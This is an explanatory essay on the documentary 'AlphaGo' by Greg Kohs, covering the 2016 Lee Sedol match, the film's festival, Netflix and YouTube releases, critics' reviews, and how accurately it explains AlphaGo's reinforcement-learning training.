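# Greg Kohs's documentary "AlphaGo": release, reception and the charge of publicity

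## What is the film, and how did it get from Tribeca to YouTube?

*AlphaGo* is a 90-minute documentary from 2017 by the American director Greg Kohs. It is about a computer program of the same name, which plays the board game Go, and the five games it played in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, a South Korean who is one of the strongest players in the game's history. DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built the program. The film opened at the Tribeca Film Festival in New York, had short cinema runs and spent two years on Netflix. It has been free on YouTube since March 2020.

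### Go and the Seoul match

Go is a Chinese game, some 3,000 years old, in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Each tries to surround more of the board than the other. The rules are simple, but in *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), puts the number of possible positions at 1 followed by 170 zeros, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but before 2015 the best Go programs still played like good amateurs, and many experts thought a win over a top professional was ten years off.

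DeepMind trained its program on human games and then through games against versions of itself. In October 2015 it invited the European champion, Fan Hui, to London for a private match. Fan lost 0–5, the first time a computer had beaten a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. DeepMind did not announce the result until January 2016, when the journal *Nature* published the method. Fan held the second of nine professional ranks, while Lee held the ninth and had won 18 international titles, so beating Fan did not show that the program could beat Lee.

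The Seoul match ran from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a prize of one million dollars, and Lee lost the first three games. In the second, the program's move 37 was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side nearer the centre, where hardly any professional would have played. Commentators took it for a mistake. According to Hassabis, the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place for the program about a hundred moves later. Lee won the fourth game after an unexpected move of his own, number 78, and the program won the fifth to take the match 4–1.

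Hassabis estimates that more than 200 million people watched, while ROCO Films' *AlphaGo*, the page where the film's educational distributor sells licences, puts the figure at over 280 million. Neither estimate comes with a method, and Hassabis and the distributor both have an interest in a large number.

### Kohs and what he filmed

Kohs learned his craft at NFL Films, the production company of American football's National Football League, and won ten Emmy Awards there, according to the biography accompanying Ian Hollander's programme note for Tribeca, *AlphaGo*. Before filming the match, he had also made two documentaries of his own: *Song Sung Blue*, which the critic Roger Ebert called "superb", and *The Great Alone*, about one competitor's comeback in the Iditarod, the long-distance sled-dog race across Alaska. In a question-and-answer text for Jackson Wild, an organisation that promotes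 nature and science films, Kohs traced his method to his football years, when he could watch the drama on the field and also had access to the people off it. He knew nothing about Go or the program when he began. He thought this helped, because he could ask questions out of plain curiosity, as most of his viewers would have.

Kohs directed the film and operated the camera. Cindy Lee edited it, Gary Krieg, Josh Rosen and Kevin Proudfoot produced it, and Volker Bertelmann, who records as Hauschka, wrote the score. The production companies were Moxie Pictures and Reel As Dirt. Tribeca's credits do not list DeepMind as a producer, but *AlphaGo* is an access documentary regardless of who paid for it. Kohs could not have made it without DeepMind's consent, since much of it takes place in rooms that only DeepMind could let him enter.

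The film moves from Oxford and Bordeaux to DeepMind's London office and then to Seoul. Jack Crosbie described the build-up in *The Strange Beauty of 'AlphaGo'*, written for the online magazine Inverse, for which he had covered the match on the night shift a year earlier. Lee tells the camera that he expects to win 5–0, or perhaps 4–1. Meanwhile, the engineers have found a bug that could disrupt the program's decisions. With the match days away, they have no time to fix it, so even a viewer who knows the result doesn't know what the bug will do.

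Crosbie thought the film depended on two moves, and Kohs had good footage of both. Lee was out of the room when the program played move 37, and Kohs shows him from above, smoking on an empty terrace, as the stone is placed on the board inside. The American Go E-Journal (2017), the American Go Association's news service, reported from the premiere that the film then cuts to the DeepMind team's room. There the team explains that the program had put the chance of a human playing that move at one in ten thousand. The program had given the same odds for Lee's move 78, which beat it in game four. At the premiere, Kohs said of that game, "That's when I knew I really had a film." Had the program won every game, the film would have had one surprise followed by a long decline.

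Lee, Hassabis, Fan Hui and two DeepMind programmers appear on screen most. The programmers are David Silver, who led the research, and Aja Huang, who sat opposite Lee and placed the program's stones. Fan had stayed on to help the team after his own defeat, and Crosbie found some of the film's most human moments in his interviews. The cast list on DocPlay, a documentary streaming service, also includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the astronomer Martin Rees, the game designer Frank Lantz, the match commentator Michael Redmond and the journalist Cade Metz, who wrote for *Wired*.

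### Tribeca and the festivals

The film premiered on Friday 21 April 2017, thirteen months after the match. Afterwards Kohs took the stage with Fan, Silver and Hassabis, three of the film's subjects, and Metz, a journalist who also appears in it. "To be a master, you must crush the cage of everything you know," Fan said. Silver said the same kind of AI could win at things other than Go and solve other problems.

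Four more showings followed at Tribeca over the next six days. The American Film Institute's Silver Theatre, in the Washington area, had booked the film for the Friday after, as the final event of the National Go Center's opening celebrations. Nobody had yet settled how the film would reach a wider audience. Tribeca's listing named Submarine as the sales agent for both the American and the international rights.

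The festivals widened that audience slowly. The film's entry on Film Platform, a streaming service for universities, lists fourteen festivals. Nine were in 2017, including London, Vancouver, Bergen and Warsaw, and five were in 2018, including Rotterdam, Copenhagen's CPH:DOX and Shanghai. The Shanghai screening was particularly useful because Crosbie reported that 60 million people had streamed the match in China alone, but neither Netflix nor YouTube, the two services that later carried the film furthest, operates openly on the Chinese mainland.

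| Result | Festival or awards body | Year | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | Denver | 2017 | Best documentary (Maysles Brothers Award) |
| Won | Warsaw | 2017 | Audience award, documentary feature |
| Won | Traverse City | 2017 | Knowledge is Power Science Prize |
| Won | New Media | 2018 | Best trailer |
| Nominated | Critics' Choice Documentary Awards | 2017 | Best sports documentary |
| Nominated | Anchorage | 2017 | Best documentary feature |
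| Nominated | Philadelphia | 2017 | Student Choice Award |

Accounts differ on which prize the film won at Warsaw. Film Platform and the film's YouTube description, *AlphaGo* (2020), call it "best documentary", while other records list the audience award, which is chosen by ticket-holders rather than a jury. The audience award is more likely. The YouTube description also lists the Traverse City prize as "best documentary", although that prize was for science films, so it uses the phrase loosely.

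The same description mentions "countless awards", but the table lists four, including one for the trailer. The film was not among the Academy's five documentary nominees for 2017, so one website's claim that it almost won an Oscar is also wrong. The nominees were *Abacus*, *Faces Places*, *Last Men in Aleppo*, *Strong Island* and *Icarus*, which won. The film's Critics' Choice nomination was in a category for sports films, which fits Kohs's account of how he saw the match.

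### Cinemas, rental and Netflix

The film had a limited release in cinemas in a few cities. It opened in New York on 29 September 2017 and ran until 5 October. For October, the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo movie screening worldwide* (2017) listed Milwaukee, Mill Valley in California, Hot Springs in Arkansas, Bellingham in Washington State, Indianapolis, Los Angeles, Easton in Maryland and Washington, DC. At least one of these, Mill Valley, was a festival screening. In Los Angeles the film played at one cinema, the NoHo 7, from 27 October to 2 November, according to the cinema chain Laemmle's page *AlphaGo*. People still had to be in the right city in the right week to see it, but the release brought press coverage, because general newspapers review films that open in New York.

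Viewers outside those cities got their first chance to see the film in December. On 6 December the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo doc now available to rent or buy* (2017) reported that the film was available on Google Play, the online shop of DeepMind's parent company. AI4K12's *AlphaGo*, an entry in a list of AI teaching resources for American schools, recommends the film for high-school pupils and older, and links to YouTube Movies, Amazon and iTunes, which also sold it. Viewers no longer depended much on where and when the film was screened, but each viewer or household still had to pay for this film specifically, and few people pay for a documentary about a board game unless they already care about the game or about AI.

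Netflix removed that obstacle for its subscribers. On Christmas Day 2017 the film's Twitter account announced that it would be on the service from 1 January 2018, and Hassabis shared the news, as Business Insider's *The documentary about Google DeepMind's 'AlphaGo' algorithm is now available on Netflix* (2018) reported. (The article also wrongly says that Lee lost every game.) Subscribers could now watch *AlphaGo* at no extra charge, and could come across it without looking for it. The number who watched is unknown, since Netflix rarely published viewing figures in those years.

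The film stayed on Netflix for two years. Kasey Moore's *What's Leaving Netflix in January 2020* listed it among the American removals for 1 January 2020, and VODzilla.co's *What's leaving Netflix UK in December 2019 / January 2020* (2019) gave the same date for Britain. Both are advance notices, but they agree, and the date is exactly two years after the film arrived, which looks like the end of a fixed-term licence. It is less certain that the film left every other country that day. Netflix's *AlphaGo* page is still online, but the company keeps such pages even for titles that subscribers in a given country cannot play.

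### Schools and group screenings

A private rental or a Netflix account does not normally entitle a teacher or a company to show a film to a group, but ROCO Films sells licences that do. A classroom licence comes as a DVD that the school may show only in class. A licence for in-person screenings adds public performance rights, so a society or an employer can show the film to its members or staff. A licence for online events provides a link and a code that work for 72 hours. ROCO also offers institutions a subscription to stream the film through Film Platform, though Film Platform's page now lists it as unavailable for streaming. ROCO lists versions in English, Korean, French and Mandarin.

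In one such event, in November 2021, the Tokyo Tech Academy for Leadership, part of the Tokyo Institute of Technology, ran a week of online discussion around the film. Participants could watch it from the 19th to the 21st. Google and ROCO Films sponsored the event. The film had by then been free on YouTube for twenty months, so participants hardly needed a licence to see it, but the event gave them a set time and other people with whom to discuss creativity and how AlphaGo worked.

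### YouTube

DeepMind released the whole film on its YouTube channel on 13 March 2020, ten weeks after it left Netflix and four years to the day after Lee's win in game four. A few weeks later, xela, a member of a Go forum, told other players in *AlphaGo/Deepmind movie now free to view on YouTube* that the release was official, free and without advertisements. According to xela, the story would not surprise them, but the behind-the-scenes footage was worth seeing.

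The YouTube release changed access to the film more than any earlier step. Viewers no longer needed a ticket, subscription or payment card, only an internet connection in a country that does not block YouTube. People could also share a link to the film, teachers could set it as homework, and newspapers could embed it. YouTube could recommend it to people who had never heard of Lee Sedol.

Let's Play Index, a site that tracks YouTube videos, lists 33,968,308 views for the film. The count is undated, but the newest videos in the same list suggest it is from about August 2025, so the total is probably higher now. The film then had eleven times as many views as the next most-watched video on the Google DeepMind channel, the recording of the first game in Seoul, which had about 3.1 million. The recordings of all five games together had 8.4 million, a quarter of the film's total. On that channel,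 far more people have seen the match through Kohs's ninety-minute film than through the games themselves. Views include repeat visits and many that ended early. The 34 million is therefore an upper limit on complete viewings on YouTube up to that date, and the true number could be anywhere below it.

YouTube remains the simplest place to see the film. ScreenSearch's *Where to watch AlphaGo (2017) in the UK* confirmed on 4 May 2026 that it was still free there for British viewers. DocPlay has it for subscribers in some regions. Kohs's team later made a second film about the laboratory, *The Thinking Game*, which reached YouTube much faster. Google released it free on the Google DeepMind channel on 25 November 2025, for the fifth anniversary of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

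## What did reviewers praise and fault?

Most reviews of the film appeared between April 2017 and March 2018, at least two years before it reached YouTube, and almost all of them recommended it. Critics liked the suspense and the two Go players. They disagreed about the music, the pace and how much anyone can learn about AI from a board game.

### The Rotten Tomatoes score

In February 2022, the film had a score of 100% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, meaning that all ten reviews counted were positive. Their average rating was 8 out of 10. The score was still 100% in April 2026, according to *David Kempler*, the site's list of that critic's reviews. The list does not include the current number of reviews for the film, but it has probably not grown much, since few critics write about a nine-year-old documentary.

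The percentage is the share of professional reviews that are positive, according to the Rotten Tomatoes FAQ. It does not measure how much critics liked the film, so a critic who thinks a film is worth seeing despite a slow last third counts as much as one who thinks it is a masterpiece. The average rating is a better guide to how much they liked it, but it leaves out reviews without a number or letter grade.

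Ten reviews are also very few. An eleventh review, if negative, would lower the score to 91%. Even if one critic in ten disliked the film, ten critics picked at random would all be positive about a third of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). And critics are not a random sample, since those who choose to review a documentary about Go are more likely to enjoy one. Rotten Tomatoes requires at least 40 reviews for a film in limited release to earn its "Certified Fresh" label. *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary about AI, has a score of 89% on the site from 53 reviews. About six of those critics disliked it, but its score is much better evidence of what critics in general thought than the score for *AlphaGo*.

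At least five critics gave *AlphaGo* star ratings. Jennie Kermode (2017), in Eye for Film's *AlphaGo*, Joshua Speiser (2018), in Film Threat's *AlphaGo*, and Charlotte O'Sullivan, in London's Evening Standard, each gave it four out of five. David Kempler, in *AlphaGo Review* for the website Big Picture Big Sound, gave it three and a half out of four, and Matt Mueller (2017), of the city news site OnMilwaukee, gave it three out of four. The five ratings average almost exactly 8 out of 10, which matches the Rotten Tomatoes average, although Kempler's reviews do not count towards that site's scores.

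### Suspense, pace and music

Critics were most impressed that the film was exciting at all. Two people sit almost still at a board for hours, most Western viewers cannot follow the moves, and anyone who had read the news in 2016 knew who won. In the Los Angeles Times review *Ancient Chinese board game treated with NFL-like drama and intrigue*, Michael Rechtshaffen compared the film to Kohs's work at NFL Films. Kempler, who had never heard of Go, found the match as exciting as a heavyweight title fight. Someone in the audience at Tribeca had also compared it to boxing, and Crosbie reminded readers that Rocky loses in his first film too. ROCO Films advertises the drama on its page for the film with quotations from Rechtshaffen, Kempler and CNN's Matt McFarland.

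Brenden Lake, then a data science fellow at New York University, wrote in his April 2017 review for MIT Technology Review that few viewers can tell from the board who is winning, so Kohs shows them Lee's reactions instead. Kohs cuts hours of thought down to a few twitches, gasps and frustrated looks, which show the audience how strong the program's last move was. Speiser added that Kohs keeps the five games from becoming repetitive by cutting away to the programmers, the commentators and the crowds.

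Kermode, who thought the film "in a curious way, a sports movie", noticed that the program starts as the underdog because Lee expects an easy win. After three defeats, Lee becomes the underdog. In Common Sense Media's *AlphaGo*, a review for parents, Brian Costello could not help rooting for Lee even while he was happy for the programmers. Kempler could not imagine anyone disliking the film, but Costello said it "isn't for everyone" and that Go is not much to look at.

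Critics disagreed most sharply about Hauschka's score. Rechtshaffen called it "propulsive", and Speiser admired how it rises and falls to build and release tension. The Verge's *How will we face being defeated by machines?*, from October 2017, criticizes the same quality, saying the music "prods and pokes" viewers as a reality show would, cueing them to feel nervous or relieved. Kohs had a reason to rely on music, since most of his audience cannot see for themselves when Lee is in trouble. But if Lake is right that Lee's face already shows this, the complaint is fair at least for the scenes at the board.

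The Verge also found that the third act dragged, with a predictable story and too many shots of people looking at computer screens. This is partly because Lee had already lost the match after three games, so little was at stake once he won the fourth. The shots of screens are easier to defend, because anyone could watch the games live in 2016, but only Kohs could show what was happening in DeepMind's control room.

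Mueller called the film's opening "a peculiar false start" because the first third seems to be about Fan Hui, who then loses, and the story moves on to Lee. He also thought Kohs relied too much on interviews to explain why the match mattered, when he should have made the audience care. Mueller added that nobody in the film explains Go thoroughly, so viewers depend on the match commentators. Others found the explanation sufficient. Kempler said the film had taught him the rules, and One Movie Punch (2018), whose reviewer used to play at a Go club, was content with a quick overview that left out the game's deeper strategy. Since Kohs tells the story mainly through people's reactions, a longer lesson would probably have slowed the film more than it helped viewers understand the game.

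Lake objected to one scene as "added theatrics". Before the flight to Seoul, the DeepMind team loads the program onto a laptop and packs it in a briefcase, as if Lee could play against the laptop alone. The program had used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors against Fan, and possibly more against Lee. This seems a worse fault than heavy-handed music, because a viewer could come away believing that a laptop beat Lee.

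### Lee, Fan and the engineers

Lake saw two human stories in the film, the scientists' and the Go players', and thought the players' story worked better on film. Much of his review is about Fan, who tells the camera after losing to the program that he no longer understands himself. Fan's wife advises him to stay off the internet, where other players may be criticising his moves.

Fan also narrates much of the film. The Verge found him its most open and poetic voice, though not a neutral one, because the program has won him over by the time he serves as a referee in Seoul. Speiser thought his remarks funny and prescient. Fan's role as narrator is a good answer to Mueller's complaint about the false start. Without the early part about him, viewers would not know who he is or that he has already been through what Lee is about to face.

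Lee says less, and Kohs relies on watching him. The Verge described a moment in the first game when Lee looks up at Aja Huang, as he would at any opponent, before remembering that Huang only places the stones. Later Lee spends 12 minutes on a single move. The program replies in about a minute and a half, as it does every time, and The Verge found "torture in this regularity". Kohs alternates close-ups of Lee's shock and frustration with his relaxed comments after the games. The film blog J.B. Spins (2017) called Lee the film's "genuinely heroic figure". The philosopher Carissa Véliz wrote in *A Sad Victory* (Practical Ethics, 2019) that news of the defeat had barely moved her, and that she was astonished by how sad it was in the film.

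Critics found the engineers most interesting when winning made them unhappy. One Room With A View (2017), a film site that covered the London Film Festival, thought the best part might be the team's struggle with its wish for the human to win. After the program wins the match, Hassabis says he cannot celebrate. The Verge found the music clumsy and the third act slow, but thought the emotions of everyone on screen seemed honest and made up for these faults.

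Science & Film's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, from the Museum of the Moving Image in New York, is less admiring. It criticizes Kohs for making little effort to leave the conference rooms, although his film is more about people than research. This is overstated, since Kohs also films the airport in South Korea, where photographers swarm around the engineers, and the streets of Seoul, where giant screens show the games. But the criticism does apply to the DeepMind team, whom the audience sees mostly at work. Kohs was there to record a match, and the same review calls it "amazing" that he was in the room at all.

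### How Go players received it

Go players already knew the games, so the film had to offer them something else. Chris Garlock, who covered the premiere for the American Go E-Journal, thought it would please players and non-players alike. He enjoyed small details such as Lee tapping his fingers as he considers a move, but thought the DeepMind team's journey "really drives the film". Lake, who came from data science, had preferred the Go players. Each reviewer may have been most interested in the people whose field he knew less well.

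Garlock was not a detached critic, because the American Go Association exists to promote Go and a popular film about the game helps it do so. In April 2019, for example, the association's *"AlphaGo" screens Thursday at American Film Institute; volunteers wanted* (2019) offered players a free pass to a screening near Washington if they helped demonstrate Go beforehand.

Opinions varied more among Go players writing for each other. Three of them discussed the film in some detail on the forum Life in 19x19, in the thread *"AlphaGo—A Documentary" (90 min) by Greg Kohs*. One, Fadedsun, came away wanting to root against DeepMind and thought that only one member of the team had shown any sympathy for Lee. Reviewers for One Room With A View and The Verge thought the same footage showed a whole team with mixed feelings.

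Another player, Sneegurd, enjoyed the film "immensely" and was glad that it explained Go only a little. But Sneegurd was unmoved by the climax, Lee's winning move in game four, and saw only a great move followed by a malfunction in the program. The Verge had described the move as a blow landed for humanity. Sneegurd also noticed how readily people on screen attributed human motives to the program, such as a wish to humiliate Lee.

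The third, eyecatcher, directs documentaries and usually prefers them less polished, with less staging and more observation without commentary. But eyecatcher thought Kohs had chosen the right form for an audience as large as Netflix's, and was nearly in tears at Lee's last interview. Three posts are too few to represent Go players in general, but they show that a player could like the film without accepting its view of DeepMind or of game four. In *Go, Baduk, Weiqi*, an online introduction to the game, a strong amateur calls the film "brilliant and moving".

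### The ideas, and what the film leaves out

Several critics thought the film was really about what happens to people when a machine surpasses them at what they do best. Kermode thought Lee had to make a psychological adjustment that everyone else would eventually face, and that recording it gave a "humble documentary historic importance". O'Sullivan said the film "gets us thinking, about thinking, in a whole new way". Mueller liked the questions it left him with, especially whether a machine that plays a baffling and successful move has created something or only carried out its code. Lake drew similar questions from Fan's story but added, in a forecast that has since dated, that literature, music, comedy and cooking were still mostly beyond AI and might long remain so.

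Speiser and Costello both took from the film the hopeful message that people can grow by playing against machines. That message rests mainly on Lee, who says after the match that he has found the reason he plays Go. The Verge accepted that this was true of Lee but doubted that it applied more widely. In Seoul the opponent, rules and result were clear, but The Verge expected most people to meet AI in vaguer forms, such as a star rating they cannot contest or an algorithm they cannot understand, with no single battle to fight and learn from.

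The film draws a general lesson from a board game, which leaves it open to the objection that other cases will be different. This objection would be unfair if Kohs had kept to the match, but according to The Verge, the final scene presents Lee's persistence as a pattern for humanity's future encounters with AI. Mueller also mentions Fan wondering near the end whether AI could become a great tool for people.

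In a closely related complaint about ethics, Science & Film found only a "passing mention" that engineers at companies such as IBM and Google should agree on ethical boundaries. Two favourable reviews inadvertently support this complaint. Rob Aldam (2017), in *LFF Review*, wrote that the film uses experts to "assuage any concerns" about future uses of AI. *AlphaGo: How AI Has Opened Our Eyes*, from the Rochester Institute of Technology's student magazine, praises the film for showing AI as "completely harmless". Kermode, however, heard several participants express fear of what AI might lead to, and thought Kohs wise to leave out the more extreme scenarios.

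How serious this fault is depends on what one takes the film to be about. ROCO Films' synopsis has two questions, what AI can reveal about an ancient game and what it will teach people about humanity, and a film limited to those could leave ethics out. But Hollander presented it at Tribeca as a film about the future of AI as well as the human mind. The ending fits that description, so the film needs more than a passing mention of what could go wrong.

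Kermode also warned that the film is not for people who want the "nitty gritty" of how such a program works. Kohs briefly explains neural networks, the layered programs that learn from examples, and how DeepMind trained AlphaGo. Kermode thought this was enough to follow the story and that any more would have distracted from it.

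## Did the film teach the public about deep reinforcement learning?

The film correctly outlines how the program learned, first by copying human players and then by improving through play against itself. It leaves out the reward that made self-play work and never links self-play to the part of the program that judged who was winning. At least one viewer repeated the outline accurately. It is much harder to tell whether the wider public learned it, because most research on reactions to the program is about the match.

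### How the program learned

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The team first trained a 13-layer neural network to imitate human players by predicting their moves in 30 million positions from games on KGS, an online Go server. For any position, the network gives every legal move a probability. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the human's move becomes slightly more probable each time. On positions outside its training data, this "policy network" predicted the human move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group.

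The team then used reinforcement learning to train the network to win rather than to predict human moves. They made a copy of it and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The copy received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. After a win, training made each move it had chosen a little more probable in that position, and after a loss a little less probable. In symbols, the change in the weights ρ is proportional to z × ∂log p(a|s)/∂ρ, where p(a|s) is the probability of move a in position s, and z is the +1 or −1. Winners make bad moves too, so a single game is weak evidence about any one move, but over many games good moves turn up more often in wins. The new network won more than 80% of its games against the original. According to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, this stage took a week on 50 graphics processors.

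The third step was a "value network", which estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on the human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million positions, each taken from a different game that the self-play network had played against itself. The errors became 0.226 and 0.234, so the value network was now almost as accurate on new positions as on those it had trained on.

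During a game, the program uses both kinds of network in a tree search, which explores possible continuations one line at a time. At each point in a line, it follows the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of the lines that have gone through that move so far. The bonus u is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the probability from the policy network and N is how often the search has tried the move. The search therefore starts with moves a human would consider, but the bonus shrinks with each visit, so the results gradually matter more. At the end of a line, the program averages two estimates of the winner, one from the value network and one from playing out the rest of the game with a faster, cruder move predictor. It uses this average to update Q for every move in the line. When time is up, it plays the move it has tried most often.

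Silver and his team found that the search worked better when the network trained to imitate human players suggested the moves, although the self-play network was the stronger player. They thought this was probably because humans consider a variety of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on one. Self-play therefore helped the finished program through the value network, which had learned from the self-play games.

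### What the film explains

The film explains the training in three sentences, about sixty words in all, according to a machine-generated transcript, Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*. Later, during game two, Thore Graepel of DeepMind visits the match commentators and describes the parts of the program.

| Step | What viewers hear | What the film leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | The program copied 100,000 games by strong amateurs | How a network learns from examples |
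| Self-play | It played versions of itself millions of times and learned from its errors | The reward of +1 or −1 |
| Value network | It estimates the probability of winning | Its training on self-play games |
| Tree search | It looks through variations, often more than 50 moves ahead | How it chooses which to follow, and the quick playouts |

The figure of 100,000 games is probably a loose rounding, since *COMS 4995 Lecture 16*, a set of university lecture slides by Zemel, gives 160,000. More seriously, the film mentions self-play in one scene and the value network in another but never connects them. Because Graepel says the policy network learned by imitating people, an attentive viewer could reasonably wonder what the millions of games against itself were for.

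The missing reward matters because the film spends some time on one of its consequences. Graepel tells the commentators that the program maximises its chance of winning, not its margin of victory. Near the end, another speaker returns to the program's "slack moves", which look lazy because they give up territory it does not need. The film could have explained in one more sentence that a win by half a point earns the same +1 as a win by fifty, so training did not favour bigger wins.

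The film's clearest demonstration of reinforcement learning is an early scene in which Hassabis shows an older DeepMind program playing Breakout, a video game where the player bounces a ball off a bat to break through a wall. The program starts with only the pixels on the screen and usually misses the ball. After 300 games it plays as well as any human. After 200 more, it has found that it can dig a tunnel at the side and send the ball behind the wall, a strategy its programmers did not know. Most viewers can see this improvement for themselves, which they could not do with Go. Even here, the film presents the score as a convenient way to measure progress and does not explain that the program learns from it.

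Move 37 could also have taught viewers something about the search, since the program chose it despite rating it as a move that almost no human would play. In the film, a team member says that the program went beyond its human guide and came up with something new. Another team member, Chris Maddison, explained more fully in the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* that human-like preferences guide the search at first, but the program can override them when it finds moves that lead to better outcomes. Without that explanation, the move can seem like inspiration.

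Part of the film's account was soon out of date. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) notes that AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, learned entirely from self-play and beat the version that had played Lee. Most of the film's YouTube audience has therefore learned about a program that first copied humans, years after DeepMind showed that this step was unnecessary. The older program is still useful for teaching. *Eric Jang*, Web Directions' introduction to a talk on building the program from scratch, calls it "still the cleanest worked example" of search, learning from experience and self-play.

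### What two viewers took from it

Two people who wrote about the film also described how the program learned. One, in Science & Film, wrote that it trained on a database of professional games and improved by playing itself and Go masters, and described this as "a technique called deep learning". Deep learning means training many-layered networks by any method, so the term covers both the imitation and the self-play. Readers would not learn from this description that trial and error with a reward is a separate idea. The games were also not professional ones, as the film states. Canaan and colleagues, who study AI in games, make the same mistake, so it is weak evidence that the film explained the matter badly.

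Véliz did better in her essay for Practical Ethics. She wrote that the program trained on 100,000 games by strong amateurs, downloaded from the internet, then played itself millions of times and learned from its mistakes. Her account follows the film almost phrase by phrase, including the figure of 100,000 games, so she very probably learned this from the film. She also repeated its comparison of about 20 possible moves in a chess position with about 200 in Go.

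Neither writer mentions the reward, the value network or the tree search. A short essay or review doesn't need to, so the omission does not prove that they missed or forgot them. Both also write for a living and may have taken notes. Their accounts do show that one viewer can come away with the correct order of events while another misses the distinction between deep learning and reinforcement learning.

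### The match had the larger audience

Many people who know that a computer taught itself Go never saw the film. They could have learned it from coverage of the 2016 match, which was front-page news. The match probably had a larger audience than the film, though the highest estimates of that audience are doubtful.

Hassabis's estimate of more than 200 million viewers may have come from a different statistic. In a post just after the match, Google reported that "tens of millions" had watched the live stream in China and, separately, that a hashtag about the match had received 200 million page views on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The two figures may agree by chance, but if Hassabis's estimate came from the hashtag figure, it counts page views, not people. ROCO Films's figure of 280 million could be a total for all five games, at an average of 56 million per game, but that would count anyone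 who watched every game five times.

Estimates for the first game are lower and more consistent. The University of Toronto article gives over 60 million viewers in China, and a commentator in the film gives the same number for China and perhaps 80 million worldwide. The few exact counts are all for DeepMind's English-language YouTube stream, which peaked at 99,896 viewers during game one, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, and at more than 65,000 during game three, according to GeekWire. Even if 60 million is somewhat too high, the first game alone probably had more viewers in China than the film has had views on YouTube (34 million).

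Google reported that the match led to a sharp rise in American searches for Go rules and Go boards, and to a surge in board sales in Korea. Aske Plaat, a computer scientist at Leiden, wrote in the April 2020 preface to *Learning to Play*, his textbook on reinforcement learning, that the program's wins had a large impact on the public perception of AI. He recalled that researchers everywhere were invited to lecture to audiences who wanted to know whether computers had finally become intelligent. This is one researcher's recollection, and it describes interest in the wins rather than in the film.

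The academic studies also measure the effect of the match. For *Us vs. Them* (2017), Oh and colleagues interviewed 22 people about how their views of AI had changed as they followed the match. The participants tended to speak of the program as an "other" comparable to a human, and feared that it could come to threaten human existence. Interviews like these can show how people think, but 22 are too few to show how common a view is. They also cannot reflect the film's influence, because the research was done before the premiere at Tribeca. The paper came out eleven days after the premiere, on 2 May 2017.

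Other researchers compared Chinese and American news coverage of the program and the match, counting how often certain themes appeared and also reading the coverage more closely. They found the Chinese press more likely to present the program as non-threatening, which they attributed to cultural differences and to the two countries' different understandings of Go. Their study measured what journalists wrote, which may differ from what readers believed.

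Canaan and colleagues also looked at press coverage, though not at a representative sample. They found that journalists were particularly interested in how little human help the program seemed to need, which made it look both more general and harder to control. One article described AlphaGo Zero as "smart and self-aware". A speaker in the film counters this kind of misunderstanding, observing that commentators had begun to call the program "he" and "she" without noticing, although it was very simple and nowhere near full AI. However, Fan also calls it "he" in the film's closing minutes, and viewers may remember him better than the earlier speaker.

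### Evidence about the film itself

Schools and other institutions have treated the film as teaching material. AI4K12 files it under "game playing" in its list of resources, but the entry repeats the film's publicity text and contains no lesson plan or learning goal. The Barbican Centre in London used scenes from it to illustrate an online exhibit, Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*. Teachers can find the film, and the classroom licence lets them show it legally, but this evidence doesn't establish how many show it or what their pupils learn.

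Common Sense Media's guide recommends the film from age ten and suggests discussion questions about how it compares with other documentaries, how it makes Go exciting, and how popular ideas of AI differ from the reality. None of the questions is about how the program learned. A family or class could follow the guide and have a good discussion about storytelling and the future of AI without mentioning reinforcement learning.

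People already studying deep learning got something else from the film. On an online forum for learners, one viewer loved it but thought it was more about humans against AI than about technical details. Another said it had prompted thoughts about machine creativity. Through reinforcement learning, this viewer wrote, machines can make far more attempts than any human, and so depend less on knowledge that others have passed down. This explains the idea better than either Véliz or Science & Film did, but the viewer probably knew much of it before seeing the film.

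Véliz's essay comes closest to separating the film's effect from the match's, because the news in 2016 left her unmoved but the film later saddened her. She did not feel that the result was a win for humanity. She wondered whether her sadness was a warning that new technology does not always make life better, and concluded that AI programs still had to be shown to improve human wellbeing. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the film may influence attitudes to AI more than knowledge of how it works.

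None of this evidence compares what viewers knew before the film with what they knew after it. A study could do this by questioning people who had not seen the film, then randomly assigning half to watch it and half to watch a documentary of the same length on another subject. Both groups would answer the same questions again straight afterwards and a few weeks later. About 160 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference between 30% and 45% correct answers. The researchers would need to ask about attitudes separately and record who had followed the match in 2016.

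Questions about a different game would be more informative than questions taken straight from the film, such as whose games the program copied, because a viewer can answer those from memory. Someone who has understood reinforcement learning should be able to explain how a program could learn draughts with no human games to copy, and what signal it would need at the end of each game.

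## Is the film publicity for DeepMind?

Calling *AlphaGo* publicity could mean that DeepMind or its owner, Google, paid for the film, that Kohs needed DeepMind's goodwill to make it, that it flatters DeepMind, or that DeepMind uses it to promote itself. DeepMind does use the film as promotion, and Kohs did need its goodwill. Nobody involved seems to have said publicly who paid for the film, and viewers can reasonably disagree about whether it flatters DeepMind.

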